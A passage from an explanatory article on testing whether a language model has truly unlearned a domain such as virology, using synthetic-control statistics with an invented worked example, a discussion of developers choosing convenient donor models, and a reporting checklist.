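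The test on never-taught facts has a different limit. Suppose there are m forget facts and n never-taught facts, and the evaluator ranks all of them by how much the model's error has changed. If the forget facts are no different, they are equally likely to occupy any m of the m + n places. The number of possible sets of places is

C(m + n, m) = (m + n)! ÷ (m! × n!)

Only one of these puts every forget fact at the low-error end, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ C(m + n, m). That is 1/70 (about 0.014) with four facts of each kind, and 1/4,845 (about 0.0002) with four forget facts and 16 never-taught ones.

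A minimum p-value of 1/70 is low enough for testing a single model. But an evaluator who tests 20 unlearned models at once has to guard against false alarms, and a standard correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, or 1/400. Four facts of each kind can't reach that, which is why Yang and Yeung's first version of the test could not reject anything. Eight never-taught facts would have been enough, since C(12, 4) is 495 and the minimum would have been 1/495. No model has to be trained on the added facts.

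Several phrasings of one fact should count as one item, because counting them separately would lower the minimum without adding independent evidence. A low minimum shows that the test can detect something, but the test may still miss a modest amount of leftover knowledge.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer says it has removed virology from a model. The evaluator has 19 donors, all trained on filtered data, and 12 benchmarks in subjects such as law and programming that virology papers could not have affected. The evaluator chooses the weights that best reproduce the *original* model's scores on those benchmarks. Three donors get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other 16 get zero. The fit error is

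√[average of (original model's score − weighted donor score)² over the 12 benchmarks] = 2 points

With 19 donors and only 12 benchmarks, some mixture of donors might match the scores by luck. To check this, the evaluator leaves out each benchmark in turn, recalculates the weights and predicts the missing score. The typical error is 2.3 points, only slightly worse than when all 12 benchmarks are used to set the weights, so the match is probably not just luck.

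Scores on the virology test have a standard deviation of 1 point across retrained models of this kind, so two of them will usually differ by less than 2.8 points. The evaluator therefore sets the margin at 3 points. The evaluator then gives the test to the donors and the unlearned model, trains them all further on virology in the same way, and repeats the test.

| | Weight | Score before relearning | Score after relearning |
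|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 0.5 | 34 | 44 |
| Donor B | 0.3 | 30 | 40 |
| Donor C | 0.2 | 28 | 36 |
| Baseline | | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| Unlearned model | | 27 | 52 |
| Gap | | −4.6 | +10.8 |

The baselines are

0.5 × 34 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 28 = 31.6

0.5 × 44 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 36 = 41.2

To estimate the gaps' uncertainty, the evaluator builds a synthetic version of each donor from the other 18 and compares the two virology scores. These 19 placebo gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, both before and after relearning. For 19 values, t is 1.73, so the 90 percent interval is the gap plus or minus 2.6 points.

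Before relearning, the interval is −7.2 to −2.0. It crosses the lower edge of the margin, so this test alone can't settle whether the model is too far below the baseline. An evaluator who checked only the upper limit and skipped the relearning test would have passed the model. After relearning, the interval is 8.2 to 13.4, entirely above the margin, so the model fails.

The unlearned model gained 25 points from the training, 15.4 more than the baseline's 9.6. Of that excess, 4.6 points only brought the unlearned model back up to the baseline. The other 10.8 points are the evidence that it had kept knowledge the donors never had.

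The error ratio after relearning is

10.8 ÷ 2 = 5.4

The evaluator calculates the same ratio for every donor, and the highest is 2.0. The unlearned model ranks first of 20, so p = 1/20 = 0.05, the smallest p-value possible with 19 donors.

The verdict doesn't depend on the exact weights either. The best of the three donors scored 44, so no weighted average of them could exceed 44, and the gap would be at least 8 points. If the placebo gaps stayed about as variable, even an 8-point gap would be clearly outside the margin.

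The design is much better at failing models than at passing them. To pass, a model's gap must be within 0.4 points of zero, because the interval extends 2.6 points either way and the margin is 3. A perfectly unlearned model would pass only about one time in five and would usually get "cannot tell". To give such a model an 80 percent chance of passing, the margin must be about three times the standard deviation of the placebo gaps, or 4.5 points here. Replication noise therefore sets only the minimum margin, and a realistic chance of a pass requires a wider margin or a more precise stand-in.

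Nineteen filtered donors would also be hard to find. At the earlier estimate of $37,000 each, training 19 models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $700,000. If a developer trained them with the original model's size and recipe, they would serve as retrained references, and the developer wouldn't need a synthetic control.

### The same scores with a poor match

Now suppose the scores in the table are the same, but the best mixture of donors misses the original model's benchmark scores by 9 points instead of 2. This could easily happen if the original is more capable than every donor. The error ratio becomes

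10.8 ÷ 9 = 1.2

Four of the 19 donors have ratios of 1.2 or more, so the unlearned model ranks fifth and p = 5/20 = 0.25.

The model's scores are the same as when it failed, and the difference is no longer significant only because the comparison is worse. The result is therefore not a pass, though a developer might present it as one. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, developers would benefit from choosing bad donors.

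The evaluator can't fail the model either. The placebo gaps came from donors whose peers matched them well, so they no longer show how wrong the baseline could be for this model. If the error on virology is about as large as the error on the benchmarks, the 90 percent interval is roughly −4 to 26. A more capable model may also learn more from the same virology training, even if it had no hidden knowledge. The gap of 10.8 could come from leftover virology knowledge or ordinary ability, so the right verdict is "cannot tell".

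The econometric literature has no agreed limit for an acceptable fit. A simple rule for removal claims is that the fit error on held-out benchmarks must not exceed the margin. The first version of the example meets this rule, with an error of 2.3 points against a margin of 3, and the second does not. The evaluator should apply the rule before running the virology test, because a stand-in that doesn't meet it can't support a pass or a fail.

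### Choosing the donors before seeing the results

There are 969 ways to pick three donors from 19, even before choosing weights. Suppose one of the unused donors had reached 52 after relearning. A developer who knew this could put all the weight on that donor, perhaps arguing that it was the most capable. The gap would then be zero, and with the same uncertainty of 2.6 points, the model would pass.

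Fixing the donors and weights in advance, as economists do, prevents this. It works best if someone other than the developer runs the forget-domain tests, because a developer who has already tested the donors privately can still choose the convenient ones.

Picking whichever set of donors fits best is not a safe alternative. In a simple example from *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026), a treated unit has a normal level of 1, the donors have a normal level of 0, and all of them vary randomly. With only one observation before treatment and enough donors, some mixture of donors will match the treated unit perfectly, but only by using donors that happened to be high at the time. Those donors later fall back to 0, so the estimated effect is wrong by 1 on average. Matching on a few noisy benchmarks likewise favours donors that scored well on them by luck.

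Pickett and colleagues then tested common practices on simulated data based on Alaska's yearly payments to its residents. They found no support for choosing between versions of the method by how close the match is.

Software settings can also change the result. The standard synthetic control software has different default rules in R and Stata, two statistics programs, for deciding how much each predictor counts. Under one of these rules, the result can depend on which category a researcher leaves out when describing a population by age or education. In an example by Pickett and colleagues, another predictor's share of the total weight varied between 25 and 46 percent depending only on that choice. An evaluator should therefore publish the software and settings along with the weights.

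Before running their analysis, Yang and Yeung wrote down what they would conclude from each possible result. They also plan to publish a cryptographic hash of their final test questions, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the questions. An evaluator could do the same with the donor list, weights and margin.

### What to report

The 16 questions that Rovera and colleagues use to assess synthetic control studies are a good model for a checklist. Several of them include "not provided" or "not discussed" as a possible answer, which makes an omission visible. For a removal claim, the evaluator should publish these items before anyone sees the forget-domain scores:

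1. The exact claim, the forget data, and whether a score far below the baseline counts as a failure.
2. Every donor considered, the reason for each exclusion, and the evidence that no donor learned from the forget data, directly or through text written by another model.
3. The benchmarks used for matching, and why the forget data could not have affected them.
4. The weights, with the software and settings that produced them.
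5. The fit error on all the benchmarks and on held-out ones, and the limit above which there will be no verdict.
6. The replication noise, how the evaluator measured it, and the margin.
7. The forget-domain tests, and the data, settings and length of the relearning.
8. The smallest possible p-value, and the chance that a perfect removal would pass.

After the tests, the evaluator should add:

9. The score of every donor and of the original and unlearned models, before and after relearning, with 90 percent intervals for the gaps.
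10. The results of all the placebo tests, including any that went wrong.
11. The error ratio, its rank among the donors, and the gap when each donor is left out.
12. Every departure from the published plan, with the reason for it.
13. The verdict, and for "cannot tell", what evidence would settle the matter.
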